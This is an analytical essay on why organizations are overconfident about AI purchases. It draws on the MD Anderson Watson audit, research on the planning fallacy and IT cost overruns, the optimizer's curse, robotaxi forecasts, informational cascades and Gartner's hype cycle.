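In February 2013, a change to the IBM contract went to the regents, who govern the University of Texas System. The UT System Board of Regents' *Consent Agenda* (2013) lists it as item 54 of 57, and also includes a series of football games against Notre Dame and a contract for snack machines. Boards normally approve the items on a consent agenda together, without discussing each one.

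A year later, according to the UT System Board of Regents' *Health Affairs Committee* (2014) papers, MD Anderson asked for up to $15 million to pay an outside firm to help take the system to community hospitals. Testing of the leukemia version had begun four months earlier, and the regents read that "the initial results are positive" and that the project "has proven the feasibility of the tool". The paper did not include accuracy figures, the number of patients or examples of errors. The main open question it identified was whether doctors elsewhere would be willing to use the system. The committee's timetable allowed 11 minutes for the request, which MD Anderson's president, three executive vice chancellors and the chancellor had all endorsed.

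In January 2014 the Wall Street Journal had reported that IBM's partnership with MD Anderson was "in a ditch". IBM's Michael Rhodin replied that the company was "quite comfortable where the business is", according to Xconomy's *MD Anderson Leverages IBM Watson in Cancer-Fighting Efforts*. The regents' paper didn't mention the Journal's report.

The doctors who trained the system gave a more mixed account in a 2015 Washington Post story, which the Daily Herald republished as *IBM Watson's next feat?*. Tapan Kadia, a leukemia specialist, said that at first "you would put in a diagnosis, and he would return a random treatment." The software sometimes confused a cold with a cold temperature, so a person had to validate every record. By 2015 the doctors were more impressed. One said Watson beat him at putting together a patient's history, and Kadia said it occasionally suggested something good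 that he hadn't thought of, though other suggestions still struck him as wrong. Senior managers were so pleased that they were preparing to train it on lung cancer and diabetes.

Kadia didn't say when the random recommendations stopped, so the system may have improved before the regents' committee met. But the regents couldn't have learned from their paper that the system had ever made random recommendations.

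#### What the audit found

CIO reports that university auditors later found that, as of September 2016, the system was not in clinical use and nobody had piloted it outside MD Anderson. IBM had stopped supporting it on 1 September. MD Anderson had also changed its medical records software that year, and the Oncology Expert Advisor couldn't work with the new software.

By then the project had cost $62.1 million, including almost $40 million for IBM and more than $21 million for the consultancy PwC. According to *MD Anderson may sever IBM Watson partnership* in Becker's Hospital Review, that total covers only payments to outside firms, so the real cost was higher. MD Anderson had extended the IBM contract 12 times and hadn't put the project through its required IT approval process. The auditors examined six purchases made without competition, worth $51.4 million, and found that two lacked the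 required formal justification.

CIO also writes that almost all of the money was paid without board approval. This is hard to reconcile with the regents' own papers, which list the IBM contract change on the 2013 agenda and record its approval. Dinsmore writes in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, a critical commentary on the project, that the regents also approved the next phase in 2014. The board may have missed many of the payments, but it had at least two chances to ask how well the system worked.

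The audit covered purchasing and contracts. The auditors wrote that it "should not be interpreted as an opinion" on the system's science or abilities, which an outside consultant was reviewing separately. So the audit is good evidence that normal controls failed, but not evidence of whether Watson's recommendations were any good. IBM said the recommendations matched experts' 90% of the time and that MD Anderson could probably have deployed the system. But according to the audit, IBM had agreed with the university that the system was "not ready for human investigational or clinical use". Even if the 90% figure is right, we don't know how dangerous the other 10% of recommendations were.

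#### Lynda Chin's defense

Lynda Chin, the scientist who led the project until 2015, denied that it had failed. In Xconomy's *UT's Lynda Chin Responds to Flap Over MD Anderson and Watson Project*, she called it a technical success and said it had always been research, "an experiment," so the rules for ordinary IT projects shouldn't apply. She added that MD Anderson's senior IT managers had attended weekly meetings and could have objected. She admitted signing one contract change by mistake, but said IBM and the other contractors had delivered what they owed, even if it no longer matched contracts written 18 months earlier.

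The university's chancellor, William McRaven, partly agreed. He wrote that goals naturally shift in research, but that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised goals.

Chin's defense is better than the headlines about a $62 million failure suggest. A leading cancer center should try some things that may not work, and a failed experiment can be worth its cost. But if the project was research, the board needed to see results, and the regents' paper instead described feasibility as proven while testing was still under way.

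The IT managers' attendance also doesn't prove that they had no objections. Chin was married to MD Anderson's president, Ronald DePinho, so anyone who voiced serious doubts would have been criticizing a project led by the president's wife. There is no evidence that anyone kept quiet for this reason, but the research on silence suggests that some people would.

Chin later told the health news site STAT that teaching a machine to read medical records was "a lot harder than anyone thought", and that even 10,000 lung cancer patients were too few to reveal the patterns she was looking for. Her detailed doubts about a system she helped build fit MacKenzie's trough well. But she was also one of the system's strongest defenders, which is closer to what Lahsen found among climate modelers.

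She may also have been right, but too early. In 2022 Agrawal and colleagues showed that general-purpose language models could work out abbreviations in clinical notes without special training, one of the problems that had taken much of her team's time. Anyone who concluded from MD Anderson's experience that software would never read medical records well made the same kind of mistake as ALPAC's readers.

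### Who gains from confidence

The mistakes at MD Anderson could all have been honest, but several of the people and companies involved had reasons to want the project to look promising. Similar reasons exist in most large AI purchases.

The vendor's interest is the most obvious. Dinsmore quotes a provision under which IBM would receive about a third of the value MD Anderson derived from Watson once the system was fully operational, with a minimum of $450,000 a month, or $5.4 million a year. IBM also badly needed a success. By 2017 its revenue had fallen for 21 quarters in a row, according to STAT's investigation, which Scientific American republished as *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*.

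STAT mainly investigated a separate product, Watson for Oncology, which IBM trained with doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center. IBM had sold it to hospitals around the world without running a clinical trial. Yoon Sup Choi, a South Korean researcher and investor, thought a trial would have been too risky for IBM because hospitals were already using the product and a poor result would have been very damaging. Andrew Norden, a former IBM health executive, replied that doctors accept many practices never tested in a randomized trial.

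Mark Kris, the doctor in charge of training the product, admitted that "it's been a struggle to update". At a hospital in Florida that had bought it, another doctor told patients that it was like a "worldwide consultation", although its recommendations came from doctors at one hospital in New York. This difference in confidence is close to what the certainty trough predicts. A hospital in Denmark compared the product's advice with its own doctors' decisions, found that they agreed only about 33% of the time, and didn't buy it.

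The vendor may also know about problems that its customers don't. According to internal IBM documents obtained by STAT, Watson for Oncology had recommended "unsafe and incorrect" treatments (Advisory Board, 2018). IBM said at the time that 230 hospitals were using it.

Inside the buying organization, the sponsor of a project usually gets the credit if it succeeds and looks bad if someone stops it early. At MD Anderson the sponsor also had a donor, the businessman Jho Low, whose foundation gave $50 million. Low and IBM Watson's chief technology officer co-wrote a promotional article in Scientific American, *Expert Cancer Care May Soon Be Everywhere, Thanks to Watson*. Dinsmore suggests that the pledge may have made the team think it needn't worry about budget approvals. The $15 million that the regents considered in 2014 came from restricted gifts, which MD Anderson couldn't simply move to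 another department, so other departments had less reason to question the spending than if it had come out of their own budgets.

Consultants can face a conflict of interest too. The regents' paper called for an outside firm to both set up the network of community hospitals and assess whether the idea was feasible. MD Anderson expected to ask for more contracts if the first phase succeeded. A firm that may get the next contract has a reason to find the idea feasible. Its staff may still give honest advice, but they aren't independent.

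Once executives have announced a plan, they have their own reputations to protect. In October 2013 MD Anderson announced that it was using Watson in "its mission to eradicate cancer", and admitting a few months later that the software wasn't ready would have been embarrassing. People can also become committed to a decision without an audience. In a 1976 experiment by Barry Staw, business students divided $20 million between two parts of a company. Students who had chosen one part for an earlier investment, and then learned that it had done badly, gave it $13.1 million on average. Students who learned that someone else had made the same bad choice gave it $9.4 million.

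Some people have incentives to oppose AI. An IT department may prefer its existing software, a rival vendor may spread doubts, and staff may fear for their jobs. Guillermo Garcia-Manero, a senior leukemia specialist at MD Anderson, told the Washington Post he was "pretty sure" that Watson would replace him. He praised it anyway, but when people who fear for their jobs do complain, an executive can easily dismiss their complaints as self-interest, even when they are accurate.

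### Executives and staff

Recent surveys suggest that executives are often happier with AI tools than their staff are. In 2025 Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, surveyed 800 senior executives and 800 other employees in the United States. Seventy-five percent of the executives but only 45% of the employees thought their company's adoption of generative AI had been successful over the past year. Section, which sells AI training, surveyed 5,000 office workers, and the Wall Street Journal reported the results in January 2026. More than 40% of executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week. Two-thirds of those below management said it saved them less than two hours or no time at all.

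Both companies can make money by helping clients close such a gap, so they had an interest in finding one. The surveys also don't show that the executives are wrong. Someone who spends the day reading reports and drafting emails may save more time with a language model than someone who deals with customers, and each may assume that others have a similar experience.

A larger academic survey found much less enthusiasm among executives. *Firm Data on AI*, a 2026 working paper, surveyed almost 6,000 of them in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. More than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Over the next three, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7%, while employees in a separate survey expected it to increase employment by 0.5%. The executives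 used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and a quarter didn't use it at all, so many of their forecasts must have rested largely on what other people had told or shown them.

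## Why plans made after a demonstration are too optimistic

An organization that approves an AI project also has to set a budget and a completion date. People are often too optimistic about their own projects, even when they haven't seen a demonstration. Kahneman and Tversky (1977) called this the planning fallacy in *Intuitive Prediction*. People who commit it predict that a project will take less time or money than similar past projects did. Scientists and writers, for example, keep underestimating how long their work will take, even though they have often missed their own deadlines.

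In the best-known test, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, phoned 37 psychology students in their final semester and asked when they would hand in their theses. On average, the students' best guess was 34 days. They predicted 27 days if everything went as well as possible and 49 if everything went as poorly as possible. They took 56 days on average, excluding four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Only 30% met their best guess, and fewer than half met even their worst-case date.

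The predictions were still informative, because students who expected to take longer usually did (a correlation of 0.77). In a second study, students were on average 74% sure of finishing a piece of academic work by the time they predicted, but only 37% did. The error was much smaller in a third study, where students had just stated their deadlines. They expected to take 6.0 days and took 7.1.

### Two ways to forecast

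Kahneman and Tversky distinguish an internal approach to forecasting, in which a planner adds up the time each step of the project needs, from an external one, in which the planner asks how long such projects usually take. The internal approach tends to give dates that are too early because many different problems can delay a project. A building, for example, is finished on time only if there are no strikes, late deliveries or terrible weather. Each problem is unlikely, but there is a good chance that at least one will happen. Planners who allow extra time for such problems rarely allow enough.

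Buehler and colleagues asked students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. On average, 71% of their thoughts were about how they would do the work, 3% were about what might go wrong, and 7% were about past projects.

Reminding people of the past wasn't enough to correct their optimism. In another experiment, students recalled that they usually finished about a day before a deadline, then predicted that they would finish the next assignment much earlier than that. The optimism disappeared only among students who also had to describe how the new assignment could turn out like the old ones. On average, they predicted 7.0 days and took 7.0, and 60% finished on time, compared with 29% of students given no such instructions. Their individual predictions were still about two days off, as in the other groups, but they were now as likely to guess too late as too early.

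This is the idea behind reference class forecasting, which uses the results of similar past projects to predict a new one.

### What a demonstration leaves out

Suppose an insurer watches an AI system read a claim for a damaged car, check it against the policy and approve the right payment in forty seconds. The executives can picture the finished product, but they haven't seen most of the work needed to use it. The insurer may keep its policies in three old databases, one of which belongs to another company. Somebody has to decide what the system should do when a policyholder has died, connect it to the software that pays claims, and check a sample of its decisions every week. The lawyers have to settle who pays when the system wrongly refuses a claim.

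Suppose that data access, handling of rare cases, integration, monitoring and liability arrangements each have an 80% chance of being ready on time, independently of one another. The chance that all five are ready is 0.8^5, or 33%. If the executives had given the AI model a 50% chance of being good enough, they should have given the whole project a 16% chance of finishing on time. A demonstration that removed all doubt about the model would double this to 33%. The executives would be right to feel more confident, but the project would still probably be late.

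A demonstration also encourages the internal approach. Kahneman and Tversky argue that knowing a case in detail, or being intensely involved in it, makes it seem unique, so people pay less attention to similar cases. An executive who has just watched the system handle a claim is likely to think about that system rather than the insurer's last three software projects. This is a reasonable inference, but nobody seems to have tested it by comparing plans made with and without a demonstration.

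### A few projects go very badly wrong

The largest study of IT budgets found more mixed results than the thesis study. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects that companies and US government agencies completed between 2002 and 2014. The median project cost almost exactly what its planners had estimated, and overruns were about as common as underruns. But on average, projects cost 1.8 times their estimates, because a small number went far over budget. In the worst case, a small software job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

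About one project in ten (495 of the 4,677) cost more than twice its estimate. Among these, the overruns follow a power law, a pattern in which extreme cases are much more common than in a normal bell curve. The fitted curve gives this chance that a project will cost more than k times its estimate, for k of 2 or more:

0.106 × (k ÷ 2)^−1.3

The curve implies that about 4% of projects cost more than four times their estimate, and 1.3% more than ten times. The actual share above ten times was higher. The curve also implies that projects in this worst tenth cost nearly nine times their estimates on average. If so, the other projects must have come in almost exactly on budget on average, so the worst tenth accounts for nearly all of the average overrun.

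This is why the average is a poor guide to planning. A manager who learned that the average project costs 1.8 times its estimate might add 80% to the budget, which would be far too much for the typical project and far too little for the ones that can ruin a company. Most budgets in the study allowed at most 15% for surprises. A company that runs ten projects like these has a 67% chance that at least one will cost more than double its estimate (1 − 0.894^10).

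Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the extreme cases come from connections between the parts of a system, since a problem in one part can force changes in many others. They produced a similar pattern in a simulation of 300 connected components. However, they assumed that a single component could cost up to 280 times its budget, so the simulation shows only that the explanation is possible. If this explanation is right, a chatbot that only answers questions from a public web page is a much safer project than one that also has to change bookings, issue refunds and update customer records.

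Actual overruns may be worse than the data suggest, because the data leave out canceled projects and only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers approached took part. A project can also stay on budget by delivering less than planned. But AI tools now do a lot of programming, so past overruns may overstate the cost of connecting a new system today.

### Why the winner disappoints

Some disappointment would occur even if nobody were biased. In "Decision Making and Postdecision Surprises" (1984), Harrison and March showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to do worse than they estimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this "the optimizer's curse". Every estimate contains some random error, and an option is more likely to rank first if its error is favorable.

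Suppose a company compares ten AI products, each of which would really save it $1 million a year. Its estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of $300,000. The highest of ten such estimates is on average 1.54 standard deviations too high, so the winner will seem to save about $1.46 million. The company will be disappointed by $460,000 a year although nobody lied or made a mistake. The more products it compares, the worse this gets:

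| Equally good options compared | Average overestimate of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.87 |

The nine rejected products looked about $50,000 worse than they were, but the company will never find this out because it measures only the product it bought.

Products usually differ in quality, so choosing the one that looks best is still sensible. If the real differences between the ten products were as large as the errors, the winner would appear to save $1.65 million on average but actually save $1.33 million. The company would have chosen well but budgeted for about $330,000 more in savings than it got.

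Demonstrations make this optimism worse if they add to the random error in estimates, for instance by making an estimate depend on one lucky run or a talented presenter. Planners can correct for this by moving each estimate toward the average for similar products, and moving it further when the evidence is weaker. Kahneman and Tversky give the same advice to a publisher who loves a manuscript. If first impressions are weak predictors of sales, he should predict only slightly above-average sales for a book that impressed him more than 95% of others did.

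### Driverless cars

In October 2015 Google's self-driving car project took Steve Mahan, who is blind, through Austin in a car with no steering wheel, no pedals and nobody else on board. It was a real driverless ride on public roads. A year later Tesla released its video of a car driving itself, and Elon Musk said a Tesla would drive from Los Angeles to New York on its own by the end of 2017, which didn't happen. Several other companies also set dates:

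| Who and when | Promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford, 2016 | Cars without steering wheels in a ride service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo AI, the company developing the technology, in 2022 |
| General Motors, 2017 | A large robotaxi service in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began paid driverless rides in San Francisco in 2022, and GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Waymo, 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguar cars by about 2022, enough for a million trips a day | Over 4,000 vehicles and about 70,000 rides a day in September 2026 |
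| Tesla, 2019 | Over a million robotaxis in 2020 | About a dozen supervised cars in June 2025, and about 1,300 robotaxis in December 2026 |
| Tesla, July 2025 | Service for probably half the US population by the end of the year | Rides in the Austin and San Francisco areas, with employees in the cars |

The table isn't a random sample, because people remember broken promises. But these were major companies with large budgets, and they were all too optimistic. The table even includes Waymo, which grew out of Google's project and has a reputation for caution.

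Waymo launched publicly in Phoenix five years after Mahan's ride, then added cities slowly. It still often limits the number of riders at first. At the start of September 2026, it was gradually admitting people who had signed up in Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026). In mid-October, it opened San Diego and Tampa to everyone (Waymo, *From the road*, 2026).

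A passenger on a demonstration ride wouldn't see much of the work behind Waymo's service. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, analyzed the company's reports to the state regulator for July to September 2026. Remote staff helped the cars 161,824 times, or about four times per 100 rides, and nearly half of all miles had no rider on board. Waymo had also stopped driving on freeways for more than two months, until the end of July.

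By September 2026 Waymo was providing more than 500,000 rides a week, according to MATR's *Waymo and Zoox Expand Robotaxi Services Across U.S. Cities* (2026), but it may still miss its latest expansion target. In February, when it served six metropolitan areas, it planned to expand into more than 20 additional cities during 2026 (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). In late October it was operating in 15 cities.

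Tesla was much later but is now growing fast. James (2026), in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*, reports that its fleet had driven 380,000 miles without a safety monitor by late July 2026 and more than a million by 3 September. In one week of October it drove 558,000 miles. Waymo had averaged 3.9 million a week that spring, according to Lambert (2026) in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, puts Tesla's fleet at just over 1,300 vehicles in early December. That is about 0.13% of the million Musk had promised for 2020. A million robotaxis is now one of the targets in his 2025 pay package.

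### Honest mistakes and deliberate ones

Planners may also give low estimates on purpose. A manager who expects a project to cost $10 million but knows the board will approve only $6 million has a reason to say $6 million and ask for more later. Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl argued in 2002 that this explains much of the overspending on public transport projects. They studied 258 projects and found that nine out of ten had cost more than planned. Costs were 28% over the estimates on average, and the estimates hadn't improved in 70 years. In their view, honest forecasters would have erred in both directions, and their estimates would have improved with experience.

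This argument is weaker than it looks, because the planning fallacy is an honest mistake that consistently makes estimates too low, and Buehler's students didn't learn from experience either. Even if every forecaster were honest and unbiased, approved projects would still go over budget on average, because governments are more likely to approve projects whose costs were underestimated (the optimizer's curse).

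There is good evidence that at least some of the optimism is sincere. Buehler and colleagues told some students that they would check the predictions for accuracy, and these students were just as optimistic as the rest. Kahneman and Tversky note that people often underestimate even when they are penalized for it. But motives also matter. According to *An Economic Model of the Planning Fallacy*, paying people for accurate predictions reduces the bias, while paying them to finish quickly makes it worse. The paper offers an explanation between error and deceit, in which people believe a task will be easy partly because they enjoy looking forward to an easy task.

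The IT data don't fully fit either explanation. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found that budgets were negotiated within the organization, which gives managers an opportunity to bid low. But the median project did not go over budget, as it would have if most managers had bid low.

Private forecasts would be the best evidence of whether a plan is deliberately or sincerely optimistic. If the completion date is 2028 in the engineers' internal schedule but 2026 in the board's paper, somebody changed it. A team that sincerely believes in 2026 will hire staff and sign leases for 2026. The timing of budget increases can also help, since a deliberately low budget should jump soon after approval, when the project is hard to cancel, while an honest one should grow as the team runs into problems. An auditor could also look for estimates that cluster just below the amount that needs a board's approval.

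This kind of evidence exists for Tesla. In March 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked a Tesla engineer about Musk's claim that the cars would be fully autonomous by the end of the year. According to the department's memo, the engineer replied that Musk's tweet "does not match engineering reality". So Musk's public forecast was more optimistic than at least one of his engineers thought was realistic. The memo doesn't show whether Musk knew this and made the claim anyway, or was one of the confident people in MacKenzie's certainty trough.

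### After the money is spent

An optimistic plan gets a project started, and the organization may then continue it because of the money it has already spent. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment. In Staw's study, for example, business students put more money into a failing division if they had chosen it themselves.

In 1985 Hal Arkes and Catherine Blumer asked people to imagine running an airline that was developing a plane that radar couldn't detect. A competitor had just started selling a better one. When the company had already spent $9 million of a $10 million budget and the project was 90% complete, 85% of people chose to spend the last $1 million. When the company hadn't started the project, only 17% chose to spend $1 million on it. The two versions differed in how much money had been spent and how close the plane was to completion. Donald Conlon and Howard Garland separated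 these factors in 1993 and found that closeness to completion mattered, while the amount already spent had little effect.

If that is right, demonstrations may encourage escalation because they make a project look nearly complete from the start. When the project is a year late, the insurer's executives can still remember watching the system approve a claim in forty seconds. They may keep paying because they think only the last 10% of the work is left, when most of it still has to be done.

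Even a project that is years late is worth continuing if its remaining benefits exceed its remaining costs. GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company. Alphabet, Google's parent company, kept paying for Waymo through years of missed forecasts and now has the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It still isn't clear which company made the better financial decision. Hong reports that the Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter of 2026, on revenue of $372 million.

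## How organizations copy one another's confidence

When a large company announces a commitment to AI, executives at other companies who never saw the demonstration behind it may assume that somebody has checked the technology carefully. But the company may itself have been following others. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) showed how a series of individually sensible decisions can go wrong in this way. In an informational cascade, each newcomer does best to follow the earlier decisions, whatever its own evidence suggests.

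### Three law firms

Suppose law firms decide one after another whether to buy an AI system that reviews contracts. Initially, there is a 50% chance that the system is worth its price. Each firm runs a small private test, which gives the right answer two times in three. The firm can also see what earlier firms decided, but not how their tests went. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it flips a coin.

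Abbott decides first, and its test goes well, so it buys the system. Baker can infer from the purchase that Abbott's test went well. If Baker's own test also goes well, it buys too. If it goes badly, the two results cancel out and Baker flips a coin. Suppose Baker buys.

Clark's test then goes badly. Abbott's purchase doubles the odds that the system is worth buying, because a good result is twice as likely with a good system. Baker's purchase is weaker evidence, since it may have come from a coin flip. Baker would have bought with probability 5/6 if the system were good and 2/3 if it were bad, which multiplies the odds by 1.25. Clark's own result halves them:

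1 × 2 × 1.25 × 0.5 = 1.25

Odds of 1.25 equal a probability of 56%, so Clark should buy the system even though its own test went badly. It would also have bought after a good test, so the next firm learns nothing from Clark's purchase and faces the same choice. Every later firm buys too, so a thousand purchases may be based on only one good test and a coin flip.

If Abbott and Baker both refuse, everyone after them refuses for the same reason. If they decide differently, their decisions cancel out and Clark starts afresh. When each test is right with probability p, the chance that the firms eventually settle on the wrong choice is:

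(1 − p)(2 − p) ÷ [2(1 − p + p²)]

For p = 2/3 this is 2/7, or 29%. A single firm that relied on its own test would be wrong 33% of the time, so watching all the others barely helps. The firms would do far better if they shared their test results and went with the majority:

| Accuracy of each test | One firm alone is wrong | A cascade is wrong | 21 firms sharing results are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
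| 60% | 40% | 37% | 17% |
| 67% | 33% | 29% | 6% |
| 80% | 20% | 14% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 10% | 6% | under 0.001% |

In this example, a firm that sees a long line of buyers should put the chance that the system is good at 71%. It will be right 71% of the time, so it is not overconfident. An executive who treats twenty purchases as twenty good tests will be overconfident, thinking the odds that the system is good are about a million to one (2^20) when they are really 2.5 to 1. Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin showed in 2010 that people who overlook their predecessors' copying in this way can become almost certain of something false.

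The calculation also assumes that the firms' tests are independent. Firms that all watched the same demonstration have only one piece of evidence between them. If it misled one firm, it misled them all, so the chance of error stays at 33% even if they share everything they know. A partner who phones three other firms and hears that they were also impressed may only be hearing about the same three-minute demonstration.

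Cascades can also make organizations too skeptical. If the system is good, there is a 29% chance that every firm ends up refusing it, so nobody uses it and learns that it works. Real companies probably see more of their competitors' purchases than their refusals, though, because few companies announce that they decided not to buy software.

#### Do people really do this?

In 1997 Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the theory in a laboratory, with private clues that were right two times in three. Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the earlier choices favored one side. But people copy less readily than they should under the theory. Georg Weizsäcker pooled 13 such experiments in 2010 and found that participants went against their own clue only when the odds that it was wrong reached about 2 to 1, when they should have done so at anything better than even. This is some reassurance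 about companies that have run their own tests, but less about those whose only evidence is a demonstration and a list of famous customers.

A cascade is also fragile because it rests on so little evidence. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe 84 growers in a New Mexico village who were offered a new hybrid corn. None grew it in 1945, but 60% did by 1947 because it yielded three times as much as the old seed. Two years later only 3% did, because the villagers had decided that it tasted worse. Growers could see the yield by looking at a neighbor's field, but they couldn't judge the taste that way.

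Because cascades are fragile, published measurements are valuable. In one of the paper's calculations, each private test is right 75% of the time, and the thousandth decision-maker is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. If outsiders publish an average of ten more tests of the same quality along the way, the 81% rises to 98%.

A respected leader can make a whole profession less accurate. If Abbott's test is even slightly more accurate than everyone else's, Baker and all the others should follow Abbott. The profession then relies on one test and is wrong about 33% of the time instead of 29%.

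### Legitimacy and fear

Organizations also copy one another for reasons that have little to do with whether a product works. In 1983 the sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell explained why organizations in the same field become so alike. Governments and large customers impose some practices, and professionals carry others from job to job. When managers are unsure what to do, they also imitate organizations that seem legitimate or successful. A hospital can more easily defend its choice of a product to its board and its regulator when leading hospitals use the same one, even if the product does nothing for its patients.

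Eric Abrahamson, who studies management fashion, argued in 1996 that consultants, business schools, gurus and magazines compete to define what counts as modern management. Managers have to look both rational and up to date, so they periodically need new techniques to adopt. Barry Staw and Lisa Epstein found in 2000 that large US companies associated with popular management techniques did no better financially than others, but were more admired and paid their chief executives more. Investors can also reward companies for following a fashion. In a 2001 study by Michael Cooper and colleagues, shares of 95 companies that added ".com" to their names beat the market by about 74% over the ten days around the announcement, regardless of how much business the companies did online.

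Fear of falling behind works differently, because a competitor's purchase changes what a company stands to lose. Suppose an insurer thinks an AI system has a 40% chance of working. Buying it would gain $5 million if it works and lose $5 million if it doesn't, an average loss of $1 million (0.4 × 5 − 0.6 × 5), so the insurer sensibly declines. Then its rivals buy the system. If it works, an insurer without it will now lose $10 million in customers, so buying becomes worth $1 million on average (0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5).

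The insurer buys the system, although it still thinks it will probably fail. If its rivals reasoned the same way, the whole industry has bought a system that no company in it expects to work, and an outsider would conclude that they all believe in it.

Executives report this kind of pressure. In the fourth quarter of 2025, 76% of the business leaders surveyed by KPMG (2025) agreed that new "AI natives" were starting to take market share, up from 14% a quarter earlier. Market share doesn't shift that fast, so most of the jump must reflect a change in the leaders' mood or the survey's method. A year later Gartner (2026), a research and advisory firm, reported that two AI risks, being displaced by competitors using AI and getting one's own AI strategy wrong, had entered the top five emerging risks in its survey of companies.

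### When to copy

A hospital has good reason to copy another hospital that has used a system for a year on similar patients and will share its error counts. It has much less reason to copy one that signed a contract last week, because that hospital has no results yet and may itself have been copying another.

Copying also makes sense when a product is more useful because others have it, as with software that exchanges files with clients, or when a mistake would cost less than a proper test. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein, who showed that managers may also imitate one another to protect their reputations. This is rational for the manager, because nobody looks unusually foolish if everybody buys the same system and it fails, but it doesn't help the company.

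### Gartner's hype cycle

Gartner has a popular model of how this shared enthusiasm rises and falls. Its hype cycle plots expectations of a technology over time. Gartner's *2026年代理型AI技术成熟度曲线* (2026), the summary of its Chinese edition on AI agents, describes five phases:

| Phase | What happens |
|---|---|
| Innovation Trigger | A breakthrough or product launch gets people talking |
| Peak of Inflated Expectations | Use grows, but there is more hype than proof |
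| Trough of Disillusionment | Excitement fades as early adopters report poor performance and low returns |
| Slope of Enlightenment | Early adopters see benefits, and others learn how to adapt the technology |
| Plateau of Productivity | The technology goes mainstream |

Gartner says the journey often takes three to five years and that some technologies "fall off along the way".

Gartner (2025) put AI agents at the Peak of Inflated Expectations in August 2025, and *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* still places them there a year later. Only 17% of organizations in Gartner's survey of technology executives had deployed agents, while more than 60% expected to within two years. Gartner (2026) also expects companies to cancel more than 40% of agent projects by the end of 2027.

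Generative AI is further along. CIO Dive reports that Gartner analyst John-David Lovelock placed it in the Trough and said expectations for AI "won't get lower than they are this year."

#### Does the curve predict anything?

In 2010, Martin Steinert and Larry Leifer pointed out that Gartner's hype cycle combines a burst of public enthusiasm and the slow, S-shaped progress of a technology in one curve without explaining why. Many of the technologies they followed through successive editions of Gartner's charts didn't move as the model implies. Ozgur Dedehayir and Steinert reviewed the wider research in 2016 and found that some technologies had gone through something like a hype cycle but others hadn't. Researchers had measured expectations in so many ways that their results were hard to compare.

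Later counts suggest that few technologies follow Gartner's hype cycle. The investor Michael Mullany reviewed the more than 200 technologies on Gartner's yearly charts from 2000 to 2016. Over 50 appeared in only one year, and only a handful, including cloud computing and 3D printing, moved along the curve in a roughly predictable way. In August 2024 The Economist estimated that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full cycle. Many become widespread without a slump, and about six in ten of those that fall into the trough never recover.

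A technology can disappear from a chart without having failed. BigDATAwire lists eight AI-related technologies that Gartner dropped from one of its charts between 2024 and 2025, including generative AI and a group of tools for managing AI's risks. Gartner placed those tools at the Peak of its separate AI chart that same summer. But it is very hard to prove a forecaster wrong when the forecaster can move or remove the entries.

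AI's recent history also fits the hype cycle poorly. In January 2026, Gartner (2026) said AI would be in the Trough "throughout 2026" but forecast 44% growth in AI spending. By May it had raised the forecast to 47%, with 110% growth for AI models. Gartner could fairly reply that much of this spending comes from technology companies building data centers, and that their customers may still be disappointed. A deeper problem is that AI agents run on generative models, so the chart placed much the same technology at the Peak and in the Trough under different names. A buyer could therefore use it to justify either rushing or waiting.

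Waiting would have been a poor choice for many organizations. During this supposed trough, the best score on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. The trough describes how people feel about a technology, which can still be improving very rapidly.

If a technology stands out because people expect more of it than of any other, those expectations are probably too high, for the same reason that the best-looking of ten products tends to disappoint its buyer. This prediction doesn't assume that expectations follow a cycle, and it doesn't show when the disappointment will come, how deep it will be or whether the technology will recover.

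### Cutting staff in advance

Some organizations cut staff before AI can do the work, which is the clearest sign that they act on expected performance. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries. According to their report's press release, *Thirty Times More Companies Cut Headcount Because They Are Anticipating AI Value* (Return on AI Institute, 2026), only 2% of organizations had made large staff cuts because of AI they were already using, while nearly 90% had cut staff or held back hiring in anticipation of future gains.

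The "thirty times" in that title comes from an unfair comparison between anticipatory cuts of any size (60%) and only the large cuts that followed real use (2%). In a January 2026 Harvard Business Review article, Davenport and Srinivasan reported that 39% had made small or moderate cuts in anticipation, 21% had made large ones, and 29% were hiring less. Comparing large cuts with large cuts gives a ratio of about ten, which is still remarkable.

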